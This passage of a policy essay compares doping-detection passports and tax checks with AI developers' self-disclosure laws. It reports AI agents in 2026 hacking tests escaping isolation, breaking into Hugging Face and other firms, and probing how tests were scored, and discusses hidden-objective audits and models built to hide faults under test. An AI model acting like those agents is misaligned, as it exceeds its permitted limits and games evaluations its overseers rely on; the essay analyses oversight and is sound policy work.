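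In a small test described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal parameters or training data, did not. This suggests that a detection rate measured with full access would not hold for an outsider who can only send the model questions, though one planted fault is not enough to establish a rate.

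Planting faults in a developer's model would require the developer's cooperation, because the developer holds the model. An independent party should still design the faults and keep the list of them, or the developer could choose easy ones or warn the checker. The most dangerous capabilities would have to be replaced with harmless stand-ins, since a model trained to help with nerve agents would itself be a hazard. With the company's agreement, a third party could test an auditor of procedures in the same way, by adding a fake record of a waived test to the files and seeing whether the auditor noticed.

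The hardest requirement is making the planted faults resemble real ones. American tax examiners tested with planted cases of unreported shop takings might have scored well while still missing nearly every foreign account. The people planting faults should try to get them past the checker, and should change their methods whenever it starts to catch them. Some of the planted models should also be designed to hide their fault when they appear to be under test.

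## Longitudinal profiles of athletes

Drug tests miss most doping largely because the athlete usually has no detectable trace of the drug on the day of the test. The drug's effects on the body last longer, so the Athlete Biological Passport records the same blood and urine measurements for years and compares each athlete's results with their own earlier ones.

Sports federations first tried one limit for all athletes. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* describes a rule in cycling and skiing that barred anyone from starting a race with a haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, above 50%. The rule removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia the day before the finish. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) reports that about 10% of elite male rowers naturally have a haematocrit above 51%, so a fixed limit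 catches some clean athletes. It also lets an athlete whose natural haematocrit is 42% raise it to 50% by doping without breaking the rule.

In 2009, the Athlete Biological Passport replaced the fixed limit with one set for each athlete. ITA's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists three modules, for blood doping, steroids, and growth hormone, the last of which WADA scheduled for launch in August 2023.

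The blood module relies mainly on two measurements. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes are the youngest red cells, which the bone marrow has released in the past day or two. EPO makes the marrow release more reticulocytes, and haemoglobin rises. When the athlete stops taking it, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones, so reticulocytes fall while haemoglobin is still high. A formula called the OFF-score picks up this combination:

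OFF-score = haemoglobin (grams per litre) − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

With haemoglobin at 150 and reticulocytes at 1%, the score is 90. If reticulocytes fall to 0.4% and haemoglobin stays the same, the score rises to 112.

### How the limits become personal

The passport software uses Bayesian statistics, which start from what is known about people in general and revise it as evidence about one person comes in. Suppose haemoglobin averages 148 grams per litre across a population of athletes. Individual athletes' averages vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 8, and each athlete's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5.

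Before a new athlete's first test, the expected range reflects both kinds of variation. Their combined standard deviation is √(8² + 5²), or about 9.4. Because 99% of readings from clean athletes fall within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, the starting range is about 124 to 172.

Now suppose that the athlete's first four readings average 152. The software estimates the athlete's true average by weighting those readings against the population mean. With n readings, the weight on the athlete's own results is

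n × 8² ÷ (n × 8² + 5²)

With four readings, the weight on the athlete's own average is 256 ÷ 281, or 91%, so the estimate is 91% of the athlete's average of 152 plus 9% of the population average of 148, which is 151.6. The variance of this estimate is 5.7. Adding the ordinary variance of a single reading, 25, gives 30.7, a standard deviation of 5.5. The new 99% range is about 137 to 166, so a reading of 168 would be above the athlete's personal limit but within the population limit.

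Most of the narrowing happens early. A single reading of 152 would bring the range down to 134 to 168, while an unlimited number averaging 152 would only bring it to 139 to 165, because the athlete's readings would still vary from day to day. According to Dragčević and colleagues, the real software also accounts for sex, age, ancestry, type of sport and altitude.

### From a flag to a ban

The software flags any reading of a main marker that falls outside the athlete's 99% range. If 1,000 clean athletes each give ten samples, about 100 of the 10,000 readings of one marker will fall outside the range by chance, and about 96 clean athletes will have at least one flag. If there were also 100 dopers and the software flagged half of them, two-thirds of the flagged athletes would be clean.

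WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, describes a value outside the range as having a "1:100 chance or less" of coming from normal variation. Strictly, this is the chance that a clean athlete produces such a value, not the chance that a flagged athlete is clean.

A 99.9% range would cut the false flags to about ten. But it would also raise the upper limit in the haemoglobin example from 166 to 170, so the reading of 168 would pass. WADA keeps the 99% range and has experts review the flags.

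A specialist office, the Athlete Passport Management Unit, sends the profile to one expert without the athlete's name. The expert weighs doping against normal physiology and illness as explanations for the profile. If the expert's opinion is "normal", routine testing continues, and if it is "suspicious", the unit recommends targeted tests or further inquiries. If the opinion is "likely medical condition", the anti-doping organisation may warn the athlete. If it is "likely doping", two more experts review the profile without knowing what the first concluded.

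All three experts must conclude "likely doping" from the same data before the case can go further. They then write a joint report, and the organisation invites the athlete to explain the readings. The experts reassess the profile in light of the explanation, and the organisation brings a charge only if they are still unanimous. If they disagree at any stage, the organisation can order more tests or combine the profile with other evidence.

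Anonymity protects the athlete best at the start of the review. WADA accepts that details in the file may later identify the athlete, and that the experts will probably know the name by the time they read the athlete's explanation. An independent tribunal is important because the experts who judge the explanation are the same ones who first suspected doping.

The procedure led to a four-year ban for the Kenyan distance runner Hillary Chepkwony (World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal, *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal*, 2026). Testers collected 17 blood samples from him between September 2022 and January 2025. His reticulocytes were abnormally low in two samples taken five days apart in August 2024, and his OFF-score was also outside its range in the later one. His haemoglobin was within his personal limits both times, so a rule based on haemoglobin alone would have missed him. The experts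 thought he had probably taken a course of EPO that began after the previous sample.

Chepkwony denied doping. His defence challenged how the samples were handled and cited a private blood test taken on the same day as the second sample. The tribunal found that the testers had followed the rules and that the private test had not measured reticulocytes. It issued its decision 20 months after the first abnormal sample and disqualified all his results from the date of that sample.

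A private test helped the tennis champion Simona Halep. A first tribunal had upheld a passport charge based mainly on a sample from 22 September 2022. On appeal, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) considered a private sample from 9 September and her surgery soon afterwards. *WTA's Halep eligible to resume tennis career with immediate effect* reports that the court was not "comfortably satisfied" that she had doped. This standard of proof, used in doping cases, is stricter than a balance of probabilities but looser than the criminal standard.

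Other panels have been warier of private tests. The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal cites an earlier CAS ruling that nobody can be sure an athlete's private results are complete. This is a familiar weakness of self-disclosure, since an athlete who has paid for ten tests can show the court only the most helpful one.

### How much doping the passport finds

The best measurement comes from the placebo-controlled trial by Heuberger and colleagues. Two specialists separately judged 47 blood profiles, 23 of them from cyclists on EPO, without knowing which cyclists had received it. An anti-doping laboratory analysed the urine samples with two methods.

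| Method | What each result covers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport, first specialist | One cyclist's profile | 91.3% | 100% |
| Passport, second specialist | One cyclist's profile | 91.3% | 95.8% |
| Standard urine test (sarcosyl-PAGE) | One urine sample | 63.8% | 95.7%; 100% after repeat analysis |
| Second urine test (isoelectric focusing) | One urine sample | 58.6% | 94.0% |

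The passport and urine figures are not directly comparable, because a passport profile combines several samples. The standard urine test detected nearly every user when well timed, but none about two weeks after the last injection. The passport's results depended much less on timing.

The 91.3% also counts "suspicious" profiles as hits. Each specialist picked out 21 of the 23 EPO users but called only 14 or 15 of them positive (61% or 65%). A suspicious profile leads to more tests rather than a ban. If three experts each had a 63% chance of calling a doped profile positive and judged independently, all three would call only 25% of doped profiles positive. That share would be higher for experts reading the same data, but it could not exceed 63%.

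Conditions in the trial mostly favoured detection. Researchers took blood as often as every two weeks, timed the samples with the injections in mind, and studied cyclists who had no reason to hide anything. However, they did not have access to WADA's software, so they built an approximation in a spreadsheet.

The passport performed much worse in a study of smaller doses. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) gave ten people EPO and raised the total haemoglobin in their bodies by 10%, about as much as a transfusion of two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of them during the treatment.

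No experts reviewed those ten profiles, so the study tested only the software. Heuberger and colleagues cite another study, with doses similar to their own, in which the software also flagged nothing, and they suggest that their own specialists saw patterns that the numerical limits missed. If so, expert review can find dopers as well as clear innocent athletes, and WADA has good reason to let experts review unflagged profiles. But nobody has shown that experts would have detected doping in the ten people in the low-dose study.

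Few athletes have been banned because of their biological passports. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* (Krumm, Botrè and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 180 violations since 2009, or about 14 a year. Positive samples lead to perhaps 1,400 sanctions a year. Dopeology's unofficial *Incidents* database lists 15 passport cases in cycling between February 2024 and March 2026.

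Norway's blood passport produced no violations on its own in ten years. *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* (Bækken, Holden and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5,516 samples that the national agency had collected from 830 athletes. The athletes may have been clean, or the passport may have deterred them, but the programme also had gaps. Of the 660 athletes in endurance sports, 44% had given only one sample, which is too few to show a change. Endurance athletes in the top testing tier had given a median of nine.

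The timing was also easy to predict. Testers took about 86% of the samples between 6 and 9 in the morning or between 6 and 11 at night, and only 12% at weekends. Predictable visits weaken the passport less than they weaken a urine test, because the effects of doping are long-lasting, but an athlete who expects a visit still has time to prepare. Bækken and colleagues recommend more flexible working hours for testers and more visits outside the athletes' daily 60-minute slots.

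Counting passport bans understates the passport's value, because agencies also use profiles to decide whom to test directly and when. If a profile suggests recent doping, a tester can return while the drug may still be detectable. In the earlier calculation, choosing test days this way more than doubled the share of dopers caught in a year. When testers collect blood for the passport outside competition, they are also supposed to collect urine so that the laboratory can look for EPO itself. For steroids, the follow-up is a carbon-isotope test that can show whether a hormone came from outside the body. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* treats the passport as a complement to tests that identify a substance. There is no published count of positive tests that began with a suspicious profile.

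The evidence on deterrence is limited. Krumm and colleagues conclude that the passport has had a deterrent effect, but they rely on a study linking its introduction to the performances of elite female runners, and they call the reduction in doping "putative". Other testing methods and publicity also changed over those years, and performance is only an indirect sign of doping. Estimates of blood doping in athletics before and after the passport's introduction were too close to show whether it deterred doping. The low-dose study also suggests that some athletes may have responded to the passport by doping less rather than stopping.

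### A stable subject

A personal range is useful only if an athlete's normal values stay fairly constant. Altitude training changes them because thin air makes the body produce more EPO. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* summarises six studies of altitude training in which 27% to 64% of the athletes had abnormal passport markers. On average, injected EPO raised haemoglobin concentration 1.7 times as much as altitude did, but the effects of very small doses were hardly distinguishable from those of altitude.

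Changes in the amount of water in the blood also affect haemoglobin readings, because haemoglobin is measured as a concentration. Two weeks of cycling stage races lowered it by 7% to 8% in the studies reviewed. A fall of 7% would take a rider from 152 g/L to about 141 g/L, and could hide a rise of the same size. To limit such effects, athletes must wait an hour after exercise before giving a passport sample, and they answer questions about altitude, extreme conditions and recent medical procedures.

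Illness, bleeding and surgery can also change blood values, but the evidence does not support every medical explanation. Dragčević and colleagues note that athletes often attribute a fall in haemoglobin to heavy menstrual bleeding, although research has found that the menstrual cycle has little effect on the blood profile. Experts can check some explanations against independent records, for instance by comparing a claimed stay at altitude with the athlete's location filings.

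The problem is more serious if an athlete was already doping when the profile began. If the athlete in the haemoglobin example had doped before the first four tests and averaged 160 instead of 152, the personal range would have been about 145 to 173. The doped reading of 168 would have passed, and so would a natural reading of 152 after the athlete stopped doping.

A clean baseline can also drift. If the first four readings average 152, a fifth reading of 168 fails. But if the next readings are 160, 164 and then 168, all three pass, because each one raises the upper limit. Heuberger and colleagues warn that frequent sampling can have this effect. As a partial safeguard, WADA's software also checks whether up to the last five values form an abnormal sequence. WADA also restarts the profile of an athlete banned for a substance that could have altered the markers, so that old doping does not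 distort the new range. Neither measure helps if an athlete has doped steadily from the start without being caught.

Athletes' bodies do at least change slowly. The same cannot be assumed of an AI model that its developer updates every few weeks.

### Markers that are hard to fake

Dopers can adapt to markers they know about. Laboratories testing for steroids used to rely mainly on the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural hormone. The ratio is usually around 1 and rises when someone takes testosterone, so WADA treated anything above 4 as suspicious. BALCO, the company at the centre of an American doping scandal, supplied a cream that contained both hormones, so it left the ratio unchanged.

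The steroid module now tracks several ratios and compares each with the athlete's own history. A personal baseline is especially useful because a common genetic variant lowers the main ratio. In one study that Dragčević and colleagues cite, 80% of Asian athletes had the variant, compared with 7% of Caucasian athletes. If the limit for that ratio were fixed at 4, people with the variant would be able to dope much more without exceeding it.

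Researchers are also trying to combine markers, since two values can each be normal but unusual together. In *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport*, Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2026) developed a single steroid score. They also cite a recent model by Eleftheriou and colleagues that analyses the steroid markers jointly and detected doping better than the existing method, which judges each marker separately. Deliu and Liseo have tried a similar approach with haemoglobin and the OFF-score, but they need more data to show how well it works.

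For blood doping, one candidate marker is the share of reticulocytes that are still immature, which changes when the bone marrow makes red cells faster or slower but does not depend on how diluted the blood is. Another is gene activity. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* found nine genes whose activity changed during and after low doses of EPO. Exercise alone changed the activity of one of them, so even markers chosen to detect small doses need to be tested for the effects of athletes' normal activities.

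### A trusted chain of custody

A profile may compare samples taken years apart in different countries, so a change in handling can look like a change in the athlete. In the passport's early years, anti-doping organisations discarded 5% to 8% of flagged samples because of procedural differences, according to Dragčević and colleagues. Laboratories now use the same type of analyser and measure each blood sample twice, repeating the analysis if the two results differ by more than a set amount.

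A device records the temperature of the blood at least once a minute on the way to the laboratory. The sample is valid only if its "blood stability score" is below 85:

blood stability score = 3 × average temperature (°C) + hours from collection to analysis

If a sample is kept at an average of 5°C, the laboratory has just under 70 hours to analyse it. Colder storage always improves the score, so a separate rule forbids freezing. Officials excluded one of Chepkwony's earlier samples from his profile because the temperature fell below zero in transit. One of the two samples used against him had spent 16.5 hours below 2°C, but the tribunal accepted it because it never froze and had a score of 64.

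These safeguards deal with accidents better than with corruption. A temperature record would not have exposed the Moscow laboratory's cover-up of positive tests.

### A clean reference population

The software's starting assumptions come from other athletes. If some of them were doping, their readings may have varied more than those of clean athletes. In the haemoglobin example, the upper limit after four readings would rise from 166 to 169 if researchers therefore estimated the variation within an athlete at 6 instead of the true 5, and the reading of 168 would pass. More tests of that athlete would not correct the error.

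The new steroid score has the same problem. On laboratory data, one version ranked a doped sample above an undoped one 97% of the time for the highest doses, but 78% of the time across all doses and the periods after treatment ended. Hopker and colleagues then tested the score on 3,905 American athletes, of whom 286 had committed doping violations. A score trained only on laboratory data ranked a sanctioned athlete above an unsanctioned one 67% of the time, and one trained on laboratory and athlete data did so 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

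Some of that drop may have occurred because real samples are messier, but the researchers also had to treat every unsanctioned athlete as clean. The evaluation therefore counted a correct high score for an undetected doper as a mistake. Training on the same labels could even lead the score to rate successfully concealed doping as normal.

Controlled trials provide better labels, but the participants are rarely elite athletes and the researchers cannot watch them all the time. Heuberger and colleagues thought it unlikely that any cyclist in the placebo group had secretly taken EPO, but could not rule it out.

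## What AI developers disclose about themselves

The law now requires companies that build frontier AI to report on themselves, much as taxpayers do. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules in August 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. All four rely mainly on self-disclosure, but they differ in how much independent detection they provide for.

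### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

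When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

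A large developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The ban on misleading statements does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

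New York and Illinois copied most of this. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how New York also shortened the reporting deadline and set up an office that can add reporting requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require independent audits of large developers.

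Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the European market can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signatories give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model before release (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). They publish only summaries, and only when publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

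| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | No audit | No audit | Annual independent audit | AI Office can demand information and access to models |
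| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European figure for fines, from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), makes a large difference to deterrence. A single penalty of $1 million would not deter a developer that gains $100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early, even if the Attorney General were certain to find out. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3% would be $600 million. That would deter a developer that weighed the fine against the same $100 million gain and saw more than a one-in-six chance of paying it. Lawsuits and lost customers may add to the cost of exposure in either place, but they too depend on somebody finding out.

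### Who can check the statements

Anyone can see whether and when a developer published a framework or a system card, but hardly anyone outside the company can see whether the contents are true. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers but does not receive models to test. The public can also report incidents to the office, which is required to review only the developers' reports. SB 53 exempts the confidential reports from the state's public records law, so researchers cannot compare them with other evidence. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information. Illinois also exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

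In Illinois, auditors will see unredacted documents, but the developer they audit will choose and pay them. The EU's AI Office can test models itself. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. For now the office prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the formal powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

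In California the developer also controls some of the definitions, whereas taxpayers cannot define their own income. The developer's framework must describe how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Because the developer can be penalized for breaking its framework, a cautious one has a reason to promise little and word it loosely.

The category of "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and it covers unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control over a model only if death or injury results. An incident without harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A near miss without deception would usually go unreported.

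Some of these gaps come from late changes to the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed certain categories of incident to those causing actual harm, added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 30% of the cost of the computing used, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

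### The case for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, bases its principles on "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) develop the argument after a year of experience with the law. They argue first that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but that waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure helps in the meantime by producing the evidence that later rules will need.

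Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so on this view they should design their own safety practices and publish the supporting evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues add that the approach has spread to New York and Illinois, and that many governments will face the same practical questions, such as how much detail a framework should contain and how to sort incident reports.

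This is a good argument for collecting reports but a weaker defence of SB 53 as it stands, because the law relies mostly on trust in developers and provides for little verification. Singer and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen the evaluation of models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

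The theory of self-reporting suggests less reason to wait. If reports are truthful only when the reporter expects a check, several years of unchecked reports will not give legislators reliable evidence for deciding whether to add checks. The reports will show what developers are willing to say, which is still useful because a published statement, unlike silence, can later prove false.

### What developers have published

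Before the laws took effect, developers reported unevenly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. All three companies had promised some form of safety reporting, and Google and OpenAI justified the gaps partly by how they had classified their own releases.

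SB 53 has made some of these excuses harder to use. A developer must issue a report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, whatever it calls the release. But the law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, and a company could try to stretch that exemption to cover an experimental version.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, measures disclosure more broadly. Companies averaged about 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not prove that the same firms had become more secretive. Companies earn points for disclosing information whether or not it is accurate, so a developer could raise its score with a detailed but false account of its testing.

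An early allegation under SB 53 led to a dispute over what a developer's framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The group could not have made the allegation without a published framework, but publication did not settle whether OpenAI had complied.

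The largest public enforcement action is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

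### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face case is the best-documented test so far of whether a developer notices and reports its own failures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that the company had detected an intrusion by AI agents, responded to it and told law enforcement. The company did not know which model had powered the agents.

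OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, but nobody yet connected this with the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026).

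OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, which is a point in favour of self-disclosure. However, Hugging Face had already caught the intruder, published its findings and involved the police, and it held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. An American with a Swiss bank account in 2009 was in a similar position once the bank's records were on their way to the tax authority. We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have been as prompt if nobody else had held a record.

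In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of that activity. OpenAI describes a failure to connect information, and nothing in its account suggests deliberate concealment. But OpenAI first told the public about the incident about eight weeks after the warning signs appeared, and did not disclose the signs themselves until three months after they appeared.

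That delay shows that a company that is slow to understand its own warnings can still meet reporting deadlines. Under the EU code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must report a serious cyberattack within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. For OpenAI, those five days would have started on 20 July at the earliest.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the incident to the state. Nobody was reported killed or injured, so the incident would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, and lawyers could dispute whether they had. The law also didn't require a transparency report for the model that did most of the damage, because that model was for internal research.

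Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details of the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. When that report appeared, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's first statement had said they were looking for the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identified matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

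The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test, in 10 of which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, but no monitoring designed for the test was running. Independent testers evidently have the same trouble as developers in noticing what the models they run are doing.

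Other developers reported similar cases. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that its models had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything. Meta confirmed a case that CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed another, which The Indian Express described in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). For these three companies, the table covers only who made the cases public and anything outsiders added.

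| Case | First noticed by | Made public by | Time taken | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | About 5 and 10 days after the agents got in | Hugging Face's evidence helped link the attack to OpenAI |
| The same agents inside OpenAI | An OpenAI team, in late May | OpenAI, on 21 July and 26 August | About 8 weeks to the first disclosure | METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and motives |
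| AISI's own test | AISI, on 28 July | AISI | 3 days from the first action to the alert | An outside software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code |
| Anthropic's four cases | – | Anthropic, from 30 July to 9 September | – | AISI reported a separate case involving an Anthropic model |
| Meta | – | Meta confirmed it in August | – | – |
| Google | – | Google confirmed it in September | – | – |

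Anthropic's disclosures began nine days after OpenAI's. One company's admission may have prompted others to search their records or made it less embarrassing to come forward, much as news of leaked bank data prompted German tax evaders to confess. But the companies were also running similar tests on similarly capable models, so the cases might have occurred close together anyway.

These few cases cannot show what share of incidents developers disclose, because the list omits any incident that nobody noticed or reported. The list also favours one kind of failure, since every case involved a hacking test in which agents reached somebody else's systems, where a victim or bystander could notice them. If a model quietly misbehaved inside its developer's network, there would be no outside victim or bystander to notice. The cases do show that a victim can detect a breach before the developer recognises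 it, and that a large developer can hold the relevant facts for weeks without understanding them.

A regulator could estimate the share of incidents that developers don't report if outsiders found enough incidents by themselves. Suppose platforms and customers independently discovered eight incidents in a year, and developers had separately reported four of them. This would suggest that developers report about half of all incidents, so if they had reported ten in total, the true number would be around 20. The estimate fails if the two sources influence each other, as they did in July, or if some incidents are invisible to both. Nobody can make the calculation yet because only one overlap is well documented.

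### Who could report on a developer

People report their taxes accurately when someone else sends the authority a matching record. SB 53 and the EU code both give outsiders a channel for reporting AI incidents, but outsiders don't have to use it. Employers must report every wage, whether or not anything looks wrong. No proposal described here would create such a duty for AI, so the following discussion of who could take it on is an inference from the tax evidence.

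Cloud providers would be the closest match to employers. They know which customer rented how many chips and for how long. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. A provider could hardly overlook a job of that size, so its bills could confirm that a developer had trained a model large enough to fall under the law. The bills would not show how the developer tested the model or what the tests found. Some developers own their data centres, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in developers that rent from them. A provider that owns part of its customer is a less reliable source than an employer, which has a reason to report wages because it wants to deduct them from its taxable income.

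Large customers see how a model behaves in their own service. A bank that sends the model the same questions every week could record when the answers changed, which would test a developer's statement that it had not modified the model. The bank could also report harm to its clients, although it might prefer to hide a failure that made it look careless. It could not observe a model that the developer used only internally.

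Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub hold logs of who entered their systems and what they left there. As potential victims, they have a strong reason to report an intruder and no reason to protect the developer. But they have difficulty identifying the developer responsible. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it had caught, whereas tax authorities can match a wage to a taxpayer because the employer's report includes an identifying number. A regulator could ease this problem by collecting technical traces from platforms and lists of server names from developers, then comparing the two. In July this would have saved four days at most, but it would help more against a developer that had decided to stay silent.

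Suppliers also hold some of the evidence. By 8 July, OpenAI had told JFrog about a flaw in a JFrog software tool that OpenAI's agents had misused. JFrog therefore had a record of a problem eight days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and almost two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role, though a notice about a flaw need not reveal how anyone found it.

The table sets some typical safety claims against the records that outsiders might hold.

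| Developer's claim | Possible outside record |
|---|---|
| "We trained no model above the legal threshold this year." | Cloud bills, unless the developer owns the data centre |
| "An outside laboratory tested this model before release." | The laboratory's contract and results |
| "We have not modified this model since March." | Customers' saved answers |
| "Our agents did not enter anyone else's systems." | Platforms' logs, if the platform noticed |
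| "We reported every test, and nobody waived a bad result." | None |
| "Agents working inside our company stayed within their limits." | None |
| "This model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent." | None |

Routine reports on the first four claims would cost little and would make some lies much riskier. But developers could respond by concealing more about the last three, just as Ecuadorian firms admitted their sales but raised their reported costs. Even if a developer's training runs and customers' records were all open to comparison, it could still leave out a test with awkward results, and no outside company would have a copy of them.

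Employees might know about the dropped test, and the laws protect some of those who speak up. A model could perhaps describe its own conduct, but that would be self-disclosure by another party with something to hide. Otherwise, an outsider has to inspect the company directly. Two reviewers, from METR and Redwood Research, did this at OpenAI with deep access. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes gaps they found in how the company monitored its own agents. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring coverage.

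## Who hires the tester and what follows a finding

METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gave them access. Most close inspection of AI developers requires the developer's permission, and the developer also pays for some of it. Sport and environmental regulation offer evidence on how well a check works when the tester depends on the organization being tested.

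### The Moscow laboratory

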